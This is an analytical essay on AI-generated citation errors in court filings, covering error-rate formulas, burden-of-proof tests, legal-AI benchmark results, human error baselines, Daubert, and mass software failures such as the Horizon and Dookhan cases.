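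Fines alone may do little to make lawyers check their citations. Suppose reading every case in a brief takes five hours, worth $1,500 of a lawyer's time, and a lawyer who skips the work has a one-in-ten chance of a $5,000 fine. The expected fine is $500, a third of what the lawyer saves. The real gap is smaller because many lawyers fear embarrassment or suspension more than the fine. Courts could close the gap in this example by raising the fine to $15,000 or the chance of detection to three in ten. Research on crime generally finds that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the penalty. Detection also protects the opposing party, which a larger fine does not.

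Courts could raise that chance cheaply by running the citations in every filing through a lookup tool before a judge reads it. In their answering brief in *Lnu*, the government's lawyers did not flag the fake cases, which a lookup would have found on the day Sethi filed. Sethi also cited *Singh v. Gonzales* for a rule about translation errors. A lookup would have missed that mistake because *Singh* is a real decision, though it concerns a late request to reopen a case.

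## What the tests imply about acceptable error rates

No American court has said what percentage of AI errors the law will accept. Judges ask whether anyone caught the error in time, whether it mattered, and which side has to prove that. Over many cases, the answers about catching and mattering become shares, which fit into a formula:

**wrong results = filings × share with an AI error × share of those errors missed × share of missed errors that change the result**

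The figures in this example are invented. If lawyers and litigants file a million papers and 1 percent contain an AI error, there are 10,000 errors. If opponents and judges miss 20 percent of those, 2,000 go unnoticed, and if 10 percent of the missed errors change the result, 200 results are wrong.

Now suppose better software halves the error rate to 0.5 percent. Readers see fewer mistakes, so they trust the tools more, check less and miss 40 percent of errors instead of 20. The number of errors falls to 5,000, but readers still miss 2,000 of them, and there are still 200 wrong results. The courts would be no better off, even though the companies could truthfully advertise the software as twice as accurate.

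Checking does tend to slacken in this way. In a 2010 review of research on people who supervise automated systems, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice does not cure it. Newer chatbots also make checking harder. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, which judges are likely to recognize, while later models cited much more obscure ones.

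Multiplying average shares from separate studies can mislead, because the errors that are hardest to spot may also do the most harm. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 errors are invented cases and 2,000 are misattributed ones. Readers miss 5 percent of the invented cases (400) and 80 percent of the misattributed ones (1,600). An invented case is often cited for a rule that real cases support, so only 2 percent of the 400 change the result, compared with 12 percent of the 1,600. The total is again 200 wrong results, but 192 of them come from misattributed cases. Eliminating invented cases would therefore cut errors by 80 percent but wrong results by only 4 percent.

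A useful error rate has to count misattributed authority. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for such a measure, in which evaluators ask whether the cited authority supports the claim in the court and on the date at issue.

### What the burden of proof does to the same errors

The formula leaves out who must prove harm, which determines how many of the 200 wrong results a court will correct. Suppose all 2,000 rulings with a missed error are appealed and look alike, so that each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the losing party must show that the error more likely than not changed the result, every appeal fails and all 200 wrong results stand. Under *Chapman*, the prosecution would have to rule out any reasonable possibility that the error contributed to the result, which it could not do when the chance is 10 percent. The courts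 would then redo all 2,000 cases, including the 1,800 that had the right result.

A strict test places the burden of bad software on the courts and the prosecution, who must repeat trials, while a lenient one leaves it with the losing parties. Landes and Posner's economic defense of harmless error concerns the same tradeoff.

Better information helps under either test. Suppose the judges' written reasons show that 200 of the 2,000 rulings rest entirely on the false authority, and that 150 of those are wrong. Parties who bear the burden can win in those 200 cases, because each ruling has a 75 percent chance of being wrong. The courts then correct three-quarters of the wrong results and redo only 50 cases needlessly.

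The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate the error rate a society can allow, given the number of wrong results it will accept. The figures in this table are invented too.

| Type of case | Share of errors missed | Share of missed errors that change the result | Wrong results accepted per million filings | Highest acceptable AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract dispute, lawyers on both sides | 20% | 10% | 200 | 1% |
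| Child custody, lawyers on both sides | 20% | 40% | 200 | 0.25% |
| Eviction, tenant without a lawyer | 80% | 10% | 200 | 0.25% |
| Jail before trial, lawyers on both sides | 20% | 10% | 20 | 0.1% |

The same software could be accurate enough for one kind of case and not for another. A custody case needs a lower error rate than a contract dispute because the judge has more discretion, so a false premise is more likely to change the order. The eviction case needs a lower rate because fewer people check for errors, even though the software is no worse and the law no vaguer. The acceptable rate is also lower for jail decisions because most people would accept fewer wrongful detentions than wrong awards of money.

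### How often the tools are wrong

Nobody has measured what share of real court filings contain an AI error. Researchers have mostly tested the software directly, and they report different figures largely because they count different things.

Liu and colleagues found that 1.23 percent of the citations from the best ChatGPT model were false, as were 6.57 percent of those from GPT-5.1. The researchers gave every model the same 92 requests, modeled on real filings that had contained false citations, and got back more than 8,000 citations, or about eleven per document. If errors fell at random, about one document in eight from the best model would contain at least one false citation, as would about half of those from GPT-5.1. Both shares would be higher if the researchers had counted misattributed cases.

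Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) measured the same gap between single statements and whole answers in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* They tested eight systems that search a legal text before answering, using 317 questions about the European Union's data protection law and a national civil code. In the data protection test, 1.5 percent of the claims from one system built on GPT-5 were unsupported or false, but its answers were long, and 20 percent contained at least one such claim. Across all eight systems, the share of answers with such a claim ranged from 8 to 48 percent. Counting only claims that the source contradicted, the range was 5 to 28 percent. The researchers built these systems themselves, and the newest model they used was GPT-5, so the figures probably overstate the errors of the best current systems.

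Software also makes errors when the right authority is missing and it should say so. Demir tested this with 5,314 passages from American court opinions, asking models to choose the correct description of a cited case. In 1,670 passages, he replaced the correct description with a similar one from another case and offered "none" as an answer. Six ordinary language models picked a wrong description in 38 to 86 percent of those passages. A specialized model that returns probabilities instead of text did so in 30 percent, but it also answered "none" for 26 percent of the passages that did contain the correct description. Demir used mostly small, inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so the results better reflect the kind of software that might screen thousands of filings than the strongest models.

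He also found that a second model is a good check. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong description 18.4 percent of the time. When he accepted its answer only if a different model agreed, that fell to 9.4 percent, but the share of passages sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3 to 12.7 percent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check. If it is ten times worse, the best arrangement usually sent more than half the passages to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2 percent or less.

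Independent tests of commercial research products are scarcer. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three legal products and ChatGPT on 200 research questions written by law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. The four products answered accurately about 80 percent of the time. However, companies could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent.

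The best-known accuracy figures for those market leaders are out of date. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reported that in 2024 tests, Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42 percent. *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (LLRX, 2026) notes that both companies have released new products, Protégé and CoCounsel, since those tests.

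The models underneath such products have improved quickly. On 5 November 2026, the best score on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* was 55.77 percent, by Gemini 4 Carbon, while a Google model from February had scored 20.67 percent. An answer fails if it leaves out any of the points that lawyers consider essential, about nine on average, so a failed answer is not necessarily false. But a statement of law that omits a condition can still mislead a judge. Averaged over all the models, the pass rate was 49 percent in health law and only 16 percent in family law, although there were only 22 family law questions.

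Software can also help reduce the share of errors missed. Liu and colleagues planted errors in passages from old appeal briefs and asked AI agents to find them. The most thorough agent, built on GPT-5, caught 84 percent of the errors, including every invented case but only 53 percent of the wrong page numbers. About six in ten of its warnings were mistaken. Another agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, was right in 76 percent of its warnings but caught only 63 percent of the errors. Some false alarms arise because the free database the agents used lacks many genuine decisions. The GPT-5 agent wrongly flagged a quarter of the genuine citations it could not find there. A court that treated a warning as proof would therefore accuse some honest lawyers.

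### How often people are wrong

An AI's error rate is hard to judge without knowing how often people make the same mistake. The most careful estimate of wrongful convictions comes from *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014), which studied 7,482 people sentenced to death in American courts between 1973 and 2004. By the end of 2004, 117 (1.6 percent) had been exonerated. That share understates wrongful convictions because many others had left death row with a life sentence, after which lawyers and courts look less hard for mistakes. With a statistical method that medical researchers use to estimate survival, the team calculated that at least 4.1 percent would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed under threat of execution.

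The 4 percent figure does not justify accepting a chatbot with the same error rate. It counts wrong results at the end of a case, after lawyers, jurors and appeals judges have had a chance to catch mistakes, while a chatbot's rate counts errors before anyone checks. The researchers also warned against applying the figure to other crimes.

Forensic error rates are more comparable to an AI tool's because they measure a single step of the work. In 2011, Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners, who knew they were being tested, wrongly matched prints from different people 0.1 percent of the time and wrongly excluded prints from the same person 7.5 percent of the time. In 2016, President Obama's science advisers calculated from this study that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306, and from a Florida crime laboratory's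 study that they could be as frequent as 1 in 18. The human error rate used as a baseline can therefore vary as much as an AI tool's.

In Vals AI's October 2025 test of legal research, lawyers working without generative AI scored 69 percent overall for accuracy, sources and presentation, while the four AI products scored 74 to 78 percent. But fewer of the lawyers' answers scored zero. The lawyers lost marks mostly because their short answers left things out. Whether the lawyers or the products are better depends on the use, because a judge can ask a lawyer to fill a gap, while an answer that fails completely may mislead anyone who relies on it.

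People also made citation errors long before chatbots. While testing their agents on briefs from 2012 to 2021, Liu and colleagues found more than ten citation errors that they had not planted, such as "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*. A reader can usually find the real case behind a typing error, so such an error does much less harm than an invented case.

### The error-rate question in *Daubert*

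Under American law, error rates matter directly when a party offers expert evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a suit over birth defects allegedly caused by the nausea drug Bendectin, the Supreme Court told federal judges to decide whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears about it. Judges should consider whether the method has been tested, peer-reviewed and published, its "known or potential rate of error", the standards that control its use, and whether scientists generally accept it. As an example of an error rate, the Court pointed to studies of a technique for identifying people by their voices.

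The Court set no maximum error rate, and a judge can admit a method with a substantial one if the jury hears about it. When Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for a 2001 paper, nearly all called the error rate useful, but only 4 percent clearly understood the concept.

A judge weighing AI evidence needs the error rate for the specific task. Face-matching software may wrongly match one pair of good photographs in a thousand. That rate is low if the police compare a robber's photo with one suspect's. If they search a million driver's license photos, the software will produce about a thousand false matches, and a blurred night-time image may produce more. A company's advertised rate rarely reflects those conditions. Furman notes that a party who offers AI output without an expert may find it very hard to establish any error rate.

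*Daubert* also does not apply to most of the AI errors in court. It governs evidence, so it does not require anyone to state the error rate of the chatbot that drafted a brief or a proposed order. Lawyers and judges are supposed to check that work themselves. Even for evidence, a low error rate does not show that a particular error was harmless. If a method is wrong once in a thousand uses and this was the time it was wrong, the defendant still needs a court to ask what the jury would have done without the error.

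### When one tool's errors repeat

The same average error rate can come from different patterns of error. Suppose a thousand clerks each handle a thousand files and misread 1 percent of them, for different reasons. The 10,000 mistakes are scattered, and a colleague who looks at a file will probably notice the mistake. Now suppose one program handles all million files and misreads one state's deadline for tenants' claims, which comes up in 1 percent of the files. The average error rate is the same, but it is 100 percent for tenants in that state whose files involve the deadline.

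Errors of this second type also get past checks more easily. If the landlord's lawyer, the tenant and the judge's clerk all consult the same program, all three will probably get the same wrong deadline, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Demir's results suggest checking with a different model, although different models can share mistakes too.

Courts have faced this problem with other sources that supplied evidence in thousands of cases. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a Massachusetts state laboratory in Boston, reported samples as illegal drugs without testing them and tampered with others. In 2014 the state's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Scott* that if Dookhan had signed a defendant's drug certificate, courts would conclusively presume that she had mishandled the sample, so the defendant did not have to prove it. But a defendant who had pleaded guilty still had to show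 a reasonable probability that he would have refused the plea if he had known about her misconduct.

Litigating that question more than 20,000 times would have taken years. In 2017 the same court ordered prosecutors to decide which of the affected convictions they were willing and able to defend at a new trial, and to drop the rest. They dropped more than 21,000. Many of those defendants had probably possessed drugs. The state gave up their convictions because it had no practical way to tell these defendants from the others, and because its own employee had caused the problem.

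Denmark's errors came from software that police used to convert phone companies' raw records into evidence of where a suspect's phone had been. In 2019 the national police discovered that the software had left out some of the data. Other records had linked phones to the wrong masts. Prosecutors stopped using the evidence for two months, ordered a review of about 10,700 cases going back to 2012, and released 32 people from pretrial detention. The missing data could have hidden an alibi as easily as evidence of guilt, so nobody could estimate the harm from the number of errors alone.

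In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers because its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing. In 2019 a High Court judge found that software bugs could have caused such shortfalls. English courts had presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone offered evidence to the contrary, which branch managers could hardly do without access to the software. By early 2024, individual appeals had overturned only about a hundred of more than 900 convictions. That May, Parliament passed a law quashing the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland for certain offenses connected with the system, except those of people who had already lost in the Court of Appeal.

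In each country, the usual case-by-case proof of harm was unworkable for a fault common to thousands of cases. Appeals courts had not found the faults. Colleagues noticed Dookhan's irregularities, the Danish police found their own software's mistake, and the branch managers proved the fault in their cases through a civil lawsuit. The most useful lesson for AI tools may be that courts need to record which program and version they used in each case. Massachusetts could find the people affected because Dookhan had signed the certificates, and a court without comparable records could not carry out the same review.

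### Whether fewer errors are enough

There is a strong case for welcoming AI that errs less than people do. Suppose that human drafters make a serious mistake in 2 percent of filings and AI makes one in 1 percent, and that readers miss 2 percent of the mistakes in both. A million filings then lead to 400 wrong results with human drafters and 200 with AI. Banning the software because it sometimes invents cases would therefore leave 200 more people with the wrong result. They would get less attention than the victims of AI errors, because an ordinary misread precedent rarely makes the news, but their losses would be just as real. The law has always tolerated harmless human mistakes, and a zero-error standard for software alone would be hard to justify.

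This argument depends on the share of errors missed, however, and harmless-error rulings provide little evidence of it because appeals courts see only the errors that somebody found and could afford to contest. If a vendor's software has never caused a reversal, the software may be excellent or its customers may never check it. Random audits would be better evidence. Courts could plant false citations in practice drafts and count how many their staff catch, as airports test baggage screeners by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray pictures. Auditing real filings is harder because missed errors are rare. In the opening example, only 2 filings in 1,000 contain one, so an auditor would have to check about 10,000 to find 20.

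Tolerating harmless errors also weakens the incentive to fix a tool. Suppose a program misstates the same legal standard in 1,000 cases, and each time the appeals court decides that the result was probably right anyway. If each result has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the judges may be right to affirm any one of them, but about 100 wrong results stand and nobody tells the company to correct the software. Aidid's threshold for arbitrary errors would not necessarily help, because a program that consistently misreads one statute is predictable. Appeals courts could help more by naming the tool and the mistake even when they affirm, so that other courts and the company could look for the same error in other cases.

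An average error rate doesn't show who bears the errors. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that benchmarks measure AI at its best, because lawyers write the questions and have already picked out the relevant facts. People without lawyers leave out important facts, bury them in long stories or start from a mistaken idea of the law, and these problems make models less accurate. Das and colleagues found some support for this, since the systems they tested generally made fewer errors on questions associated with legal experts than on those associated with ordinary citizens.

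People without lawyers are also less likely to catch the errors, some of which are hard even for professionals to spot. A public defender told Cheong and colleagues that the AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis often cite cases that do not support the principle they are cited for. The defender noticed by reading the cases, but a tenant facing eviction may not know how to do that. According to Lou and Shin, 98 percent of tenants in New York eviction cases had no lawyer in 2013.

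So AI could reduce wrong results overall and still make things worse for the people least able to correct them. Suppose that before AI, a million filings led to 400 wrong results, 200 against people with lawyers and 200 against people without. With AI, the numbers are 40 and 260. The total falls by a quarter, but wrong results against people without lawyers rise by 30 percent. A court system that counted the two groups separately would notice the increase, and could check citations first in filings against people without lawyers.
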